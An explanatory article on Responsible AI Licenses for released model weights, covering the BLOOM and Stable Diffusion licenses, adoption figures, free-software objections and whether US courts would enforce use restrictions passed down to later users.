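# Responsible AI Licenses in the debate over releasing model weights

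## What a Responsible AI License says and why BLOOM and Stable Diffusion adopted one

A Responsible AI License, or RAIL, is a license for an AI model (or for related code, data or software) that forbids a list of harmful uses and requires anyone who passes the model on to impose the same ban. The best-known versions otherwise let anyone download the model for free, modify it and sell products based on it. BigScience, a research collaboration of about a thousand people, released its language model BLOOM under such a license in 2022, and the image generator Stable Diffusion followed that August. Llama from Meta, Gemma from Google and some DeepSeek models later came with similar terms. The licenses matter to the debate over releasing models because a developer who publishes a model gives up most other means of controlling it.

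### Weights, open source and licenses

The core of such a release is the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own hardware, where the developer cannot monitor it. They can also fine-tune it by training it further on new data, which changes its weights and behavior. According to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on advanced open-weight AI, developers cannot recall weights after release, and fine-tuning can bypass built-in safeguards. A developer who wants to attach conditions therefore has to do so before the first download.

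An open-weight model is one whose weights the public can download, whatever the license allows people to do with them. Open source is narrower. The Open Source Initiative's definition, which comes from software, bars a license from discriminating against any field of endeavor. A RAIL does discriminate in this way, so it is not an open source license, as the RAIL Initiative, which promotes RAILs, concedes in its FAQ. The term also fits AI badly because a model depends on training data and training code as well as weights, and a developer can publish one and keep the others. The OECD (2025), an intergovernmental economic organization, calls "open-source AI" a misleading legacy term and prefers degrees of openness, which rise with the number of components a developer releases. Open-weight models made up more than half of the commercially available foundation models (general-purpose models that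 others build on) in 2025, according to the OECD's *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models*.

*Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2022), the paper that sets out the case for RAILs, uses "license" only in the sense of a contract, in which the owner of a copyright or patent lets other people use the work under certain conditions. In AI policy, the word often means a permit that a government issues before someone may build or sell a system. Under a RAIL, no authority inspects the model or vets the user. If a user breaks the conditions, the owner has to act, in the last resort by suing for breach of contract or for infringement.

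### The choice before 2022

Large companies that offered AI as an online service could already put conditions on its use, because every customer had to accept a contract and the company could cut off access. Research teams that wanted to release the model itself had a harder time. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) reports that many teams could not afford custom legal agreements, so they either released their work with no restrictions on use or did not release it at all. Standard licenses such as MIT and Apache 2.0 are permissive, meaning that they allow any use and require little more than preserving notices.

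OpenAI was cautious about releasing its language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. At first it published only a much smaller version of GPT-2, citing the risk that people would use large models to produce deceptive or abusive text at scale. It held back the full model's weights, the dataset and the training code. It let researchers use GPT-3 only through its own servers. Contractor and colleagues point out that very few outsiders could reproduce what OpenAI withheld, because GPT-3 reportedly cost more than $10 million to train.

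The third option, a behavioral-use license, grants rights to an AI artifact on condition that nobody uses it for certain listed purposes. McDuff and colleagues date the proposal to 2018, and the RAIL Initiative released its first prototype licenses, for source code and finished software, in January 2019. Contractor and colleagues recommend the approach as less extreme than withholding a model. They argue that ethical guidelines have no means of enforcement and legislation lags behind the technology, whereas any developer can already use contract and copyright law.

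Their second argument is that developers know the weak points of their own systems. To illustrate, Contractor and colleagues turned the limitations stated in the published fact sheets of five IBM models into license terms, which are more specific to one system than any rules a legislature would write. A weather-forecasting model was trained only on data from the northeastern United States, so its sample clause bars forecasts for anywhere else. An object-recognition model performed badly in poor light, so its clause bars use in law enforcement, security and surveillance.

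The paper also cites the license for JSON, a common data format, as a cautionary example. That license once acquired the condition that people use the software "for Good, not Evil". Most users can persuade themselves that they are not doing evil, so the condition rules out almost nothing. To deter anyone, a behavioral-use license has to name the particular uses it prohibits.

It is harder to tell how much real demand this met. McDuff and colleagues interviewed four developers who had released prominent AI projects under such licenses, and all four described a conflict between wanting to share their work and worrying about its uses. One said that drafting a license was "not our expertise", which explains why a ready-made text would spread. But these four interviews don't show what developers who chose otherwise wanted.

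### The BLOOM license, clause by clause

BigScience built BLOOM so that people who had no part in its development could study a large language model, so withholding it would have been pointless. The group first discussed a non-commercial license. According to Jernite, Talat and colleagues (2022) in *Social Context of LLMs*, it dropped the idea because nobody could clearly define a commercial application, and because whether a use was commercial often had less to do with the risk of harm than other features of the use did. Even a charity, for example, can run a discriminatory screening tool. BigScience decided to restrict particular uses instead.

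The result was the BigScience RAIL License v1.0, dated 19 May 2022 (BigScience, 2022). It covers the model's weights and its saved states from training. It does not cover the training data, and its use restrictions do not apply to the accompanying code. The license defines a derivative as any modified version of BLOOM, or any other model made to behave like BLOOM by transferring patterns from its weights, internal activations or output. A team that trains its own model on text from BLOOM in order to imitate it has therefore made a derivative, even if it copies none of the weights.

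Under paragraphs 2 and 3, each contributor gives the user a perpetual, worldwide, royalty-free copyright license to reproduce, adapt, sublicense and distribute the model, and a similar patent license to make, use and sell it. The patent license ends if the user sues anyone claiming that the model infringes a patent. BigScience calls both grants irrevocable but makes them subject to the terms of the license, which contain everything that distinguishes a RAIL from a permissive license.

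Paragraph 4 governs redistribution. "Distribution" includes offering the model as an online service, so a company that keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access has to comply as well. Whoever distributes BLOOM or a derivative must:

- write the use restrictions, as an enforceable provision, into any agreement that governs the model, and notify the next users of them;
- give recipients a copy of the license;
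- mark the files they changed;
- keep the existing copyright, patent, trademark and attribution notices.

Otherwise they may set their own terms for their version.

The license depends on its pass-through clause, which requires anyone who distributes the model or a derivative to include the restrictions in their own terms. In an example from the RAIL Initiative's FAQ, a company fine-tunes the model into a customer-service chatbot, which is a derivative. The company may sell the chatbot under an ordinary commercial contract, but that contract must contain the restrictions, and so must the contract of any customer who resells it. The FAQ compares this to "copyleft", the rule in some software licenses that modified versions must stay under the same terms. The comparison is only partly right, because the pass-through clause preserves a set of bans and leaves the other terms open, whereas copyleft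 preserves the freedom to use and change the code.

Paragraph 5 binds users to the restrictions and obliges them to require the same of their own users. It counts fine-tuning and evaluation as uses, so preparing the model for a forbidden purpose is already a breach. In *Open RAIL M Unclear* (2023), the lawyer Kyle Mitchell points out that the later general version of the license requires distributors to make the restrictions enforceable, but not to enforce them.

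The restrictions themselves stand in Attachment A, which has thirteen items. Among other things, a user may not use BLOOM or a derivative to

- break any applicable law;
- generate or spread verifiably false information with the purpose of harming others;
- generate or spread text without stating clearly that a machine wrote it;
- give medical advice or interpret medical results;
- produce information for law enforcement, the courts, or immigration and asylum procedures, such as a prediction that a person will commit a crime.

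These items use different tests. The ban on false information depends on the user's purpose, so an honest mistake is no breach. Two items on discrimination cover any use that has a discriminatory effect, whether or not the user intended it. The medical item depends on neither purpose nor effect, which makes it easy to state but also easy to break without malice. A hospital that carefully validated a fine-tuned version would still violate it, and so would a student who asked the model about a rash.

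Paragraph 6 covers outputs, the text the model produces. BigScience claims no rights in them. The user is accountable for them and their later uses, and no use of an output may violate the license. A company can therefore publish a BLOOM-written brochure as its own, but the restrictions still apply to what it does with the brochure. In the remaining paragraphs, BigScience disclaims warranties and most liability and reserves a right to restrict the model remotely when someone violates the terms.

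### Where the restrictions came from

Jernite and colleagues trace the list to BLOOM's model card (a document that describes how a model works, what it is for and where it fails), the opinions of BigScience participants from several disciplines, scientific evidence and regulation then being drafted. They single out the draft EU AI Act, especially articles 5 and 6 and Annex III, which dealt with prohibited and high-risk uses. The BLOOM card on Hugging Face puts biomedical, political, legal and financial uses out of scope, along with scoring people for jobs, education or credit and making critical decisions automatically. It also warns that the model produces statements that look factual but may be wrong. The license turns part of this advice into prohibitions: the medical ban, the ban on use in law enforcement and asylum cases, and a ban on fully automated decisions that harm someone's legal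 rights. It has no general ban on financial or political uses.

The license also refers to an ethical charter that participants had drawn up together. In the charter, BigScience commits to releasing its results openly while "taking into account the risks", and leaves the detail to the license and the model card. The charter therefore supplied the reasons for having restrictions, but the specific restrictions draw more on the model card and the draft law. As a result, some address people who mean harm, and others address well-meaning people who might trust an unreliable model.

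BigScience invited comments on the license, and one showed how a broad clause can affect people nobody had in mind. In yjernite's thread *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, the user murawaki, who worked on linguistic steganography, objected to the rule that machine-generated text must carry a disclosure. Linguistic steganography hides secret messages in ordinary-looking text and could help people get around censorship. It fails if the text carries a disclosure that a machine wrote it, so the clause would threaten the whole field if other developers copied it. A BigScience member thanked murawaki and promised to discuss the point with colleagues.

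### From BLOOM to Stable Diffusion

After the BLOOM license came out, people kept asking whether they were allowed to redistribute the model and their own versions of it. They were, but the name "RAIL" did not make this clear. The RAIL Initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License* notes that two other recent models, OPT-175 and SEER, had licenses that also qualified as RAILs but permitted only research. In response, the Initiative introduced a naming scheme, which it explains in *From RAIL to Open RAIL*. The letters D, A, M and S show whether the restrictions cover data, an application, a model or source code. The prefix "Open" marks a license that offers the artifact free of charge and lets recipients relicense it as they choose, provided they keep the restrictions. Under this scheme, the BLOOM license was an OpenRAIL-M.

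But BLOOM's license was written for BLOOM alone, and other developers wanted to use it. BigScience (2022) therefore issued a general version, the BigScience Open RAIL-M License, dated 18 August, with small changes. It widened the wording from text to any content, including images and code. It also reworded the disclosure rule, which now applies when someone places undisclosed machine-made content in a context such as a stream of automated tweets. On a plain reading, the new rule would not cover a steganography experiment that stays in the laboratory, but it would cover using steganography against a censor. The change was not a response to murawaki's comment, which came later and cites a paper from that November. The ban on impersonating others now lists deepfakes as an example and makes an exception for people who consent.

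Stable Diffusion appeared four days later under an adapted text, CompVis' *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022). CompVis, a research group, governs the license with the company Stability AI. The grants, the pass-through clause and the rule on outputs are the same as in the general version, but the list has eleven items instead of thirteen because it omits the disclosure rule and the ban on impersonation. The RAIL Initiative's FAQ records the deletion without explaining it. Dropping the disclosure rule is understandable for a tool that artists would use, since a label on every picture would be a nuisance. The missing ban on impersonation is odder, because an image generator is an obvious tool for deepfakes. Someone who makes a fake picture of a real person without consent breaches this license only if the picture falls under another item, for instance because it defames or harasses that person or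 breaks a law.

Stability AI had a practical reason to want a license like this. A week after the launch, Willison (2022) wrote that the crucial difference from OpenAI's image generator DALL-E was that Stability AI had released the whole thing. Open Future's *Stable Diffusion text to image generator released under an open license* (2022) adds that the model ran on most recent consumer hardware, so most users would never use a server that the company could shut off. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* describes the license as permissive, open to commercial use, and focused on ethical and legal use, for which the user is responsible. The license had to accompany every copy of the model, and any service that ran the model had to show the license to end users. The company also included a classifier, on by default, that removed some unwanted images, and told users they could readily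 adjust its settings.

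## How a license is meant to set norms and assign responsibility

Defenders of RAILs expect the license to influence mainly people who would follow a clear rule if they knew of one. Their argument does not rely on lawsuits, because developers cannot monitor downloaded models. *Responsible AI Licenses* (Muñoz Ferrandis, 2023) gives the fullest version of this argument. Muñoz Ferrandis wrote it from inside the RAIL Initiative and Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models.

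### From a list of bans to a custom

Muñoz Ferrandis argues that every license communicates how the owner wants people to treat the work. An owner who chooses the GNU General Public License (GPL), the best-known copyleft license, wants people to give their improvements back to the community, whereas one who chooses the MIT license makes almost no demands. Developers have used both licenses for so long that they understand these expectations without studying the legal text, and most respect them.

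Muñoz Ferrandis expects RAILs to acquire the same standing. The first developer, who knows the model's limits, lists what counts as misuse, and everyone who passes the model on has to repeat the list. Over time, people who work with models are meant to learn the restrictions and treat them as a custom of the field. The pass-through clause also makes each redistributor a licensor who can object to misuse, which Muñoz Ferrandis calls an ability and not a duty. This makes some practical sense, because a company that sells a fine-tuned chatbot knows who its customers are and BigScience does not.

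Kyle Mitchell, in *Open RAIL M Unclear*, wondered how much the license was meant to express ethical concern and how much to go after unethical uses, since its terms could have done more. On Muñoz Ferrandis's account, expressing that concern is how the license works, so Mitchell's point is only partly a criticism. RAIL authors made a similar case in a webinar hosted by the Open Source Initiative. According to the summary in the initiative's *Should OpenRAIL licenses be considered OS AI Licenses?*, they wanted the AI community to regulate itself and establish norms, partly in reaction to the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy exploited Facebook users' data.

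The comparison with the GPL is imperfect because outsiders can often spot a breach of the GPL by examining the product, whereas a breach of a use restriction usually happens out of sight. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use*, point out that a code scanner may detect RAIL-licensed code but will have difficulty detecting what it is used for. They describe tools for tracking adherence as "severely lacking". A norm can survive without policing, but it is harder to establish when nobody sees who follows it.

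The custom will also change nothing unless users comply, and those most likely to comply are firms with lawyers and a reputation to lose. Legal advice gives indirect evidence of whether they will. In August 2026 the law firm Cooley told companies that the license is the "threshold issue" when they consider an open-weight model. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* includes a checklist that advises them to confirm that the license permits their planned deployment and to trace the licensing history of any weights that an intermediary has modified. A company that follows this advice will read the list of banned uses before it installs the model.

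Cooley mentions acceptable-use restrictions alongside limits on commercial use, branding requirements and bans on training a competing model. The advice is about the client's legal exposure, which can come from a missing logo as well as from a discriminatory application. It shows what lawyers recommend, but not whether clients follow it or whether any of them dropped a harmful project as a result. Firms that consult lawyers are also unlikely to want a model for harassment. If the license influences them, it is probably by stopping well-meant uses that would break its terms, such as when a supplier of hospital software notices the medical ban and picks another model.

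Direct evidence would have to come from misuse rates. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) leave this to future work in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*. They suggest comparing misuse across models with more and less complete documentation and terms, but warn that causes would be hard to establish.

### Who answers for harm

The BLOOM license also makes the user accountable for outputs, while BigScience disclaims warranties and most liability. Chae and colleagues note that the common open source licenses have a disclaimer too. A RAIL adds specific promises by the user.

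Suppose a start-up fine-tunes a model whose license bans medical use, then sells it to a clinic under a contract that repeats the ban. If the clinic uses the model to interpret test results anyway, it can hardly complain that the model was unfit for diagnosis, because it agreed not to use it for that. If the start-up left the ban out of the contract, the start-up broke its promise to the developer.

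A patient who gets a wrong diagnosis never agreed to the terms between developer, start-up and clinic, so those terms do not decide what the patient may claim. That depends on the law of negligence and defective products, which differs between countries. In court, the developer would present the ban as a warning, but the patient's lawyer might present it as proof that the developer foresaw this use and released the model anyway.

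For companies, the division of responsibility mostly affects costs. Providers of hosted AI services often promise to cover certain legal claims against their customers. Cooley warns that a company running an open-weight model itself may have no such protection, whether the output infringes a copyright or is harmful, inaccurate or discriminatory. It therefore recommends human review and technical safeguards. This risk gives companies an incentive to be careful, but they would have the same incentive under an Apache license, which also disclaims liability.

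Developers have used these terms to show governments that they take precautions. In 2024 Meta cited its acceptable use policy for Llama 2 to the US telecommunications agency NTIA as a safety measure. A critic could reply that Meta gets credit for the policy while its users take the blame for any breach. The legitimacy of the terms is also open to question, since a private company alone decides what to forbid. Drawing on work by Kevin Klyman, Chae and colleagues argue that such restrictions are defensible only if they are clear, predictable and proportionate, and if society largely agrees that the conduct is wrong. A ban on harassment easily meets these conditions, but BLOOM's blanket medical ban, though clear, is harder to call proportionate.

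### How many developers use such terms

If use restrictions were becoming a custom, developers should be adopting them widely, and at first they did. In a 2024 study, McDuff and colleagues found 209 Hugging Face repositories under a RAIL in September 2022, or 1% of those with a license. The count rose to 4,035 (10%) by January 2023 and to 41,700 (24.0%) a year later, when only Apache 2.0 covered more repositories. RAILs ranked fourth by downloads, behind Apache, MIT and Creative Commons licenses.

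Image generators made up the largest group of these repositories because of Stable Diffusion. Anyone who publishes a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion has to keep its restrictions, so the developers of an unknown share of the 41,700 repositories had no choice about including them. The count therefore reflects Stable Diffusion's popularity as well as how many developers liked its license.

Two later studies used other samples.

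| Date of data | Sample | What the study counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 (McDuff and colleagues) | 174,163 Hugging Face repositories with a license | RAILs, with the Llama 2 license counted separately | 24.0% |
| 2025 (McDuff and colleagues) | 1.7 million repositories, almost 650,000 of them with a license | RAILs, a term the study uses for any license with behavioral-use clauses | 12.1% |
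| 11 January 2026 (Chae and colleagues) | The 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face | Models whose documentation refers to a use policy | 21.2% |

In the 2025 study, open source licenses accounted for 61.5%. Both percentages must refer to the licensed repositories, since fewer than 40% of the 1.7 million had any license. On that reading, roughly 78,000 repositories were restricted, which is far more than in January 2024 but a much smaller share. McDuff and colleagues describe adoption as increasing, which fits the number of restricted repositories better than their share. The comparison is uncertain because the two studies may not have sorted licenses in the same way.

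The 2026 figure does not show a recovery. The two larger samples count a hobbyist's experiment as much as Llama, whereas Chae and colleagues looked only at widely downloaded models. Their result also depends on how they treated Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba. Alibaba has published a usage policy for Qwen, but neither the model cards nor the licenses mention it, so Chae and colleagues did not count Qwen toward the share. Counting Qwen, which made up 19.2% of the sample, would have brought the share to about 40%.

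Another kind of evidence comes from a website that generates custom RAILs. Users choose a research-only, proprietary or open release and specify what the license covers. The site supplies ten mandatory clauses and offers fifteen optional ones. Between March 2024 and May 2025, people generated 308 licenses, excluding obvious tests. Research-only licenses were the most popular type, and nearly half of the 308 covered source code. McDuff and colleagues interpret this as organic demand that arose with little publicity. The scale is small, though, and people who generated a license may not have released anything under it.

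They also see a consensus forming on what to forbid. The BigScience, Llama and Gemma licenses, for example, all restrict harassment, each in its own words. Most of the licenses they compared share at least 10% of their two-word sequences with some other license, a low bar. The agreement is clearer in the topics covered, since almost all of the seven licenses in the 2024 study had clauses on discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law. Developers who write restrictions tend to write similar ones, but there is less support for the other part of Muñoz Ferrandis's prediction, that restrictions will become normal. In January 2026, permissive licenses covered 61.4% of the most-downloaded models.

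### Llama, Gemma, DeepSeek and Qwen

A few large developers heavily influence these figures, because people who build on their models inherit the terms. Meta's Llama 2 license includes an acceptable use policy and restricts commercial use by some companies. Google released Gemma with a prohibited use policy, and the Chinese company DeepSeek attached use restrictions to its V2 and V3 models. McDuff and colleagues credit these releases with speeding up adoption.

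The policies that Chae and colleagues compared in 2026 all forbid harming others, breaking the law and deceiving people, but their other prohibitions differ. DeepSeek's policy bars military use, and Llama 4's forbids failing to disclose certain information. A breach ends the Llama license, whereas the Gemma and DeepSeek terms provide for restricting the offender's use.

DeepSeek then released its reasoning model R1 under the MIT license, so building a military application on R1 does not violate DeepSeek's terms. Chae and colleagues write that DeepSeek applies its restricted license to all its models except the distilled ones (smaller models trained to imitate a larger one). That cannot be right for R1, which is not distilled and whose license file, cited by McDuff and colleagues, is the MIT license. The distilled models carry both the MIT license and the terms of the model they started from,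 so a version built on Llama still falls under Meta's policy, although DeepSeek imposes no such restrictions.

Other developers have changed their licenses. Stable Diffusion moved from a RAIL to an open source license and then back to a RAIL. The Allen Institute for AI dropped the use restrictions on its training dataset, Dolma, which allowed it to release the OLMo models, trained on that data, under Apache 2.0. McDuff and colleagues suggest that developers hesitate because nobody has standardized the clauses or tested them in court.

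Alibaba appears to compromise by releasing most Qwen models under an Apache license and listing forbidden uses in a separate policy. Chae and colleagues explain why that policy may bind nobody. The Apache license gives everyone broad rights to use, modify and share the model without agreeing to anything further, and its conditions for redistribution do not include obeying a use policy. To bind a user, the policy would need that user's consent, or at least proper notice. US courts have generally been skeptical of terms that a website merely links to, and a person who downloads Qwen may never see the policy. Even if a user knew of it, the license would still permit what the policy forbids.

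The sanctions in Alibaba's policy, such as warnings and removal, suit a service that Alibaba runs but have little effect on a copy of the model on somebody else's computer. A developer who wants use restrictions to be binding has to write them into the license, which is then no longer an Apache license in substance.

### The objection from software freedom

The Free Software Foundation and the Open Source Initiative reject use restrictions on principle. The free software movement recognizes four freedoms: to run a program for any purpose, to study it, to share it and to share modified versions. A list of forbidden uses limits the first. The Open Source Initiative's *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source* objected to Llama 2's acceptable use policy on this ground, and its *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source* repeated the verdict for Llama 3.

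The definition rests on the argument that nobody knows in advance which uses will turn out well. The Decoder's *Meta's LLaMA 2 is not open source, says open source watchdog* reports the Initiative's example of the Linux kernel, which has ended up in medical devices, airplanes and rockets. Meta's policy restricted work with controlled substances and critical infrastructure, where a language model might do a lot of good.

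People also disagree about what is wrong. The GNU Project's *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them* describes hypothetical licenses that forbid drawings of Mohammad or experiments with embryonic stem cells. If developers may write their morals into a license, they may include morals that most people don't share. The RAILs in use are mild by comparison, but the worry is about the practice of putting moral restrictions in licenses, which Muñoz Ferrandis hopes will spread.

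In April 2026 the Free Software Foundation called RAILs "nonfree and unethical." It also argued, in a statement quoted in Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses*, that people who want to control their own computing need the training data, training settings and source code as well as the model. The Foundation objected that a RAIL does not require developers to provide any of these, yet lets them advertise the result as responsible. It prefers strong copyleft licenses and public support for free tools.

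The complaint about missing components is sound but not specific to RAILs. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (September 2026) made much the same complaint about open-weight models in general, and it applies as much to R1, under its MIT license, as to BLOOM. The complaint about advertising is more pointed, since readers can easily mistake the word "responsible", which describes the license terms, for a description of the model.

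McDuff and colleagues, who support RAILs, reply that behavioral-use clauses are optional for developers and that nobody proposes to make them compulsory. They use the name RAIL to distinguish these licenses from open source ones, and they concede that restrictions could slow research or cause confusion. Muñoz Ferrandis denies wanting to standardize values, and argues that a developer who chooses an open source license also conveys a message, roughly "Do whatever you want with it" (an admitted caricature), and that a developer who is worried about a model should be able to say something else.

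This answers the complaint about the label. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about freedom, because the clauses are optional only for the first developer, and everyone who builds on the model has to accept them and pass them on. A better defense is that releasing a model under a RAIL gives people more freedom if the team would otherwise have kept it private, though it gives them less if the team would otherwise have chosen the MIT license. In 2022 many developers could plausibly say they would otherwise have kept their models private, but that is harder to claim now that so many of the most popular models come with no use restrictions.

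The EU AI Act exempts developers of general-purpose models from some documentation duties if they release the model under a "free and open-source license". A RAIL does not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source, but the Act has its own test, under which the license must allow people to access, use, modify and distribute the model. A RAIL allows all of that for most purposes, so whether it qualifies depends on how much restriction is acceptable under the Act. Without the exemption, developers would have more paperwork, mainly technical documentation and information for companies that build on the model. Cooley notes that exempt developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. According to Chae and colleagues, the exemption does not cover models that pose a systemic risk, whatever their license. The Act presumes this risk for the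 largest models, those trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

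## Whether the terms bind later users and survive redistribution

A company that has never dealt with BigScience may end up running a model built on BLOOM. Whether the license's bans bind that company depends on what rights BigScience has against parties it has never dealt with, and in practice also on whether the company knows about the bans. The computer scientist Peter Henderson and the law professor Mark Lemley conclude in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025) that many use restrictions on open-weight models are probably unenforceable in the United States. They cite an earlier skeptic, the lawyer Kate Downing, who wrote the 2023 essay *AI Licensing Can't Balance "Open" with "Responsible"*.

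### Who owns the weights

An open license relies on copyright. Anyone who copies or modifies a program needs the copyright owner's permission, and the license gives it on certain conditions. A person who ignores the conditions infringes the copyright, even if they never signed anything. RAILs rely on the same mechanism. The preamble to BigCode's *CodeML Open RAIL-M v0.1 License*, a RAIL for models that write code, names permissive open source licenses as the inspiration for its grant of rights. But if nobody owns a copyright in the weights, people don't need permission to copy them, and the developer can't use copyright to enforce the license's conditions.

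Henderson and Lemley think that US copyright probably does not protect model weights. Copyright protects only what a human author creates. In its 2023 guidance on AI-generated material, the Copyright Office compared a prompt to instructions for a commissioned artist, since the user asks for a picture but the machine determines what it looks like. Similarly, engineers choose the training data and method, but an automated process sets the billions of individual numbers. Copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and weights can be viewed as a procedure for turning inputs into outputs.

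Courts protect object code, the ones and zeros that a computer executes, although hardly anyone can read it, and a developer could argue that weights are similar. Henderson and Lemley distinguish the two because object code is mostly a translation of a text that a programmer wrote, and weights have no such original. They also doubt that a developer could claim the weights as a compilation of training data. Most developers scraped that data from other people, and a company that authors are suing will not want to argue that its model contains their books. Copyright probably protects the software that runs the model, but users can replace it with another program that reads the same weights.

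All this is a prediction, since Henderson and Lemley had no test case. Even if a court recognized copyright in weights, the owner could not enforce every license term through it. The owner could sue for infringement only over conditions tied to the rights that copyright covers, such as copying, adapting and distributing. Other promises in a license are enforceable as a contract, if at all. The pass-through clause governs distribution, so it could probably be enforced through copyright. A ban on giving medical advice has no obvious connection to copying, so a developer might still need contract law to enforce it.

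### What a contract can add

A contract binds only the people who agree to it, whereas a copyright applies to everyone. US courts generally enforce terms that a user has to click to accept, and users now have to do this on the official download pages for Llama and Stable Diffusion. But the same weights often circulate on other pages where users don't have to accept any terms.

The wording of the general OpenRAIL-M makes it less clear whether later users are bound. Mitchell (2023), in *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, notes that distributors must "require" their users to "comply" with the restrictions, but the license never uses the word lawyers look for in a contract, which is that users must "agree" to them. It also requires an "enforceable" provision without specifying who may enforce it. Mitchell outlines a stronger license that would oblige distributors to bind their users and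 enforce the terms, let the original developer intervene, and give victims of misuse a right to sue. Better drafting would make the terms easier to enforce against people who accepted them, but it could not create an agreement with someone who never saw them.

Even a valid contract may be unenforceable because of preemption, the rule that federal law overrides conflicting state law. Contract law is state law, while the Copyright Act, a federal law, determines what people can own and what everyone may copy. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce a contract that stops people from copying material Congress left free, because enforcing it would let a company create its own private copyright.

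Courts disagree about when copyright law overrides a contract. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a federal appeals court in Chicago upheld the contract, reasoning that contract rights differ from copyright because they require agreement. The federal appeals court in New York took a stricter view in 2022, when it threw out a claim by Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, that Google had copied its transcriptions in breach of its terms of service. Genius did not own the lyrics, and the court found that its claim amounted to an attempt to control copying. In 2024 a federal judge in California, William Alsup, rejected similar claims by the social network X against a company that scraped public posts. He objected that X was creating its own copyright system by imposing terms on hundreds of millions of people. He added that state privacy laws would not raise this problem, because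 they protect a different interest.

These cases explain why Henderson and Lemley think responsible-use terms are more likely to survive than bans on competition. A company that forbids customers to train a rival model on its model's outputs is trying to control how others copy and reuse text it doesn't own, much as Genius did. A ban on impersonating real people concerns the purpose of a use, and it protects privacy and reputation. Judges may also be reluctant to strike down a term that prevents obvious harm. The terms most likely to survive are specific and have little to do with copying. By that standard, a ban on deepfakes without consent is a fairly good candidate, while "Don't break the law" is a poor one. Even good candidates could fail if other courts adopt Alsup's reasoning.

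The pass-through clause may be more vulnerable than the bans it extends to later users. Henderson and Lemley list rules about copies and derivatives, such as Llama's naming requirement, among the terms that strict courts are likely to preempt, and a duty to attach conditions to every copy looks like a rule of that type. If the weights are protected by copyright, the pass-through clause has a firm legal basis, though some of the bans are doubtful. If they are not, a few bans might survive as contract terms between the developer and the first user, but the clause extending them to later users probably would not.

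### One model in three pairs of hands

Suppose a laboratory releases a language model under an OpenRAIL-M license that forbids harassment. A student fine-tunes the model and uploads the result under the MIT license. A company then builds the student's version into a chat app, and a customer uses the app to harass a neighbor.

The student clicked to accept the license, which formed a contract with the laboratory. The student broke that contract by redistributing the weights under a bare MIT license, which drops the use restrictions that the RAIL Initiative requires any new license to keep. The laboratory can sue, but it would struggle to show how much money it lost, and students rarely have much to pay. Mitchell remarks that in such cases the owner may win little more than a promise to stop. If the student had taken the weights from a page that required no click, even the contract claim would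 be doubtful.

The company accepted the MIT terms it saw on the label and made no agreement with the laboratory. If the weights are under copyright, the student could not give away the laboratory's rights, so the company is infringing without knowing it. The laboratory could demand that the company either restore the bans or stop using the model. If the weights are not under copyright, the laboratory probably has no claim against the company. It can still ask the company to restore the bans, and a company that cares about its reputation might agree.

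The customer accepted the app's terms of service, which don't include the laboratory's restrictions because the company didn't know of them. The laboratory has no contract with the customer. Copyright would not help much either, since the app runs on the company's servers and the customer never copies the weights. The neighbor may have a case under harassment law but can't rely on the license.

Even if everyone had kept the restrictions, they might not have helped. Mitchell discusses a nearly identical case and cannot tell whether the victim or the original developer could sue the harasser, or whether the original developer could sue the company in the middle for failing to enforce its terms. He compares the victim's position to that of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit that sued the television maker Vizio over code under the GPL. The Conservancy had not written the code, but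 it argued that buyers of the televisions were entitled to enforce the license because it was meant to benefit them.

### Why the terms might deter people anyway

By 2025, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court over a responsible-use term, despite clear evidence of misuse. Meta came closest to enforcing its rights when it sent copyright takedown requests to sites that hosted unofficial copies of the first Llama model. It gave up as the copies spread and recipients began to contest the requests.

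Developers also have reasons not to sue. Many trained their models on data scraped from websites whose terms may have forbidden scraping. If a developer persuades a court that terms of use are binding, those websites can use the ruling against it. If the developer loses, it may set a precedent that weakens everyone's terms. Henderson and Lemley expect companies to enforce bans on competition long before bans on harm, because competition threatens their revenue. A research collaboration like BigScience has no revenue from its model to protect, so it has even less reason to pay for a lawsuit.

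They nevertheless concede that the terms can be useful as a signal. A corporate user may obey a doubtful restriction to avoid a long lawsuit, even one it would probably win. They cite research by Tess Wilkinson-Ryan which found that people feel they should keep to a contract even when the law would not enforce it, and they have seen AI companies threaten to enforce their terms. This fits Cooley's legal advice that a company should check the license first. But the terms cannot influence users who do not see them, such as the company in the example, which saw an MIT label instead.

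### How often the terms disappear

Two studies by overlapping teams measured how often licenses change between a model and the applications that use it. In the earlier study, *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) started with 9,112 popular models on Hugging Face. They searched GitHub for Python programs that mentioned these models, and analyzed the structure of the code to confirm that a program ran the model rather than just naming it in a comment. They then compared the model's license with the licenses in the application's repository, using compatibility rules they had extended to cover AI-specific licenses.

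Of 362,424 links between a model and an application, 128,568 (35.5%) had conflicting licenses. In 84.9% of these conflicts, the model had an AI-specific license, the category that includes RAILs, and the application had a permissive one. Applications built on models with AI-specific licenses kept a license in that category in only 0.4% of cases.

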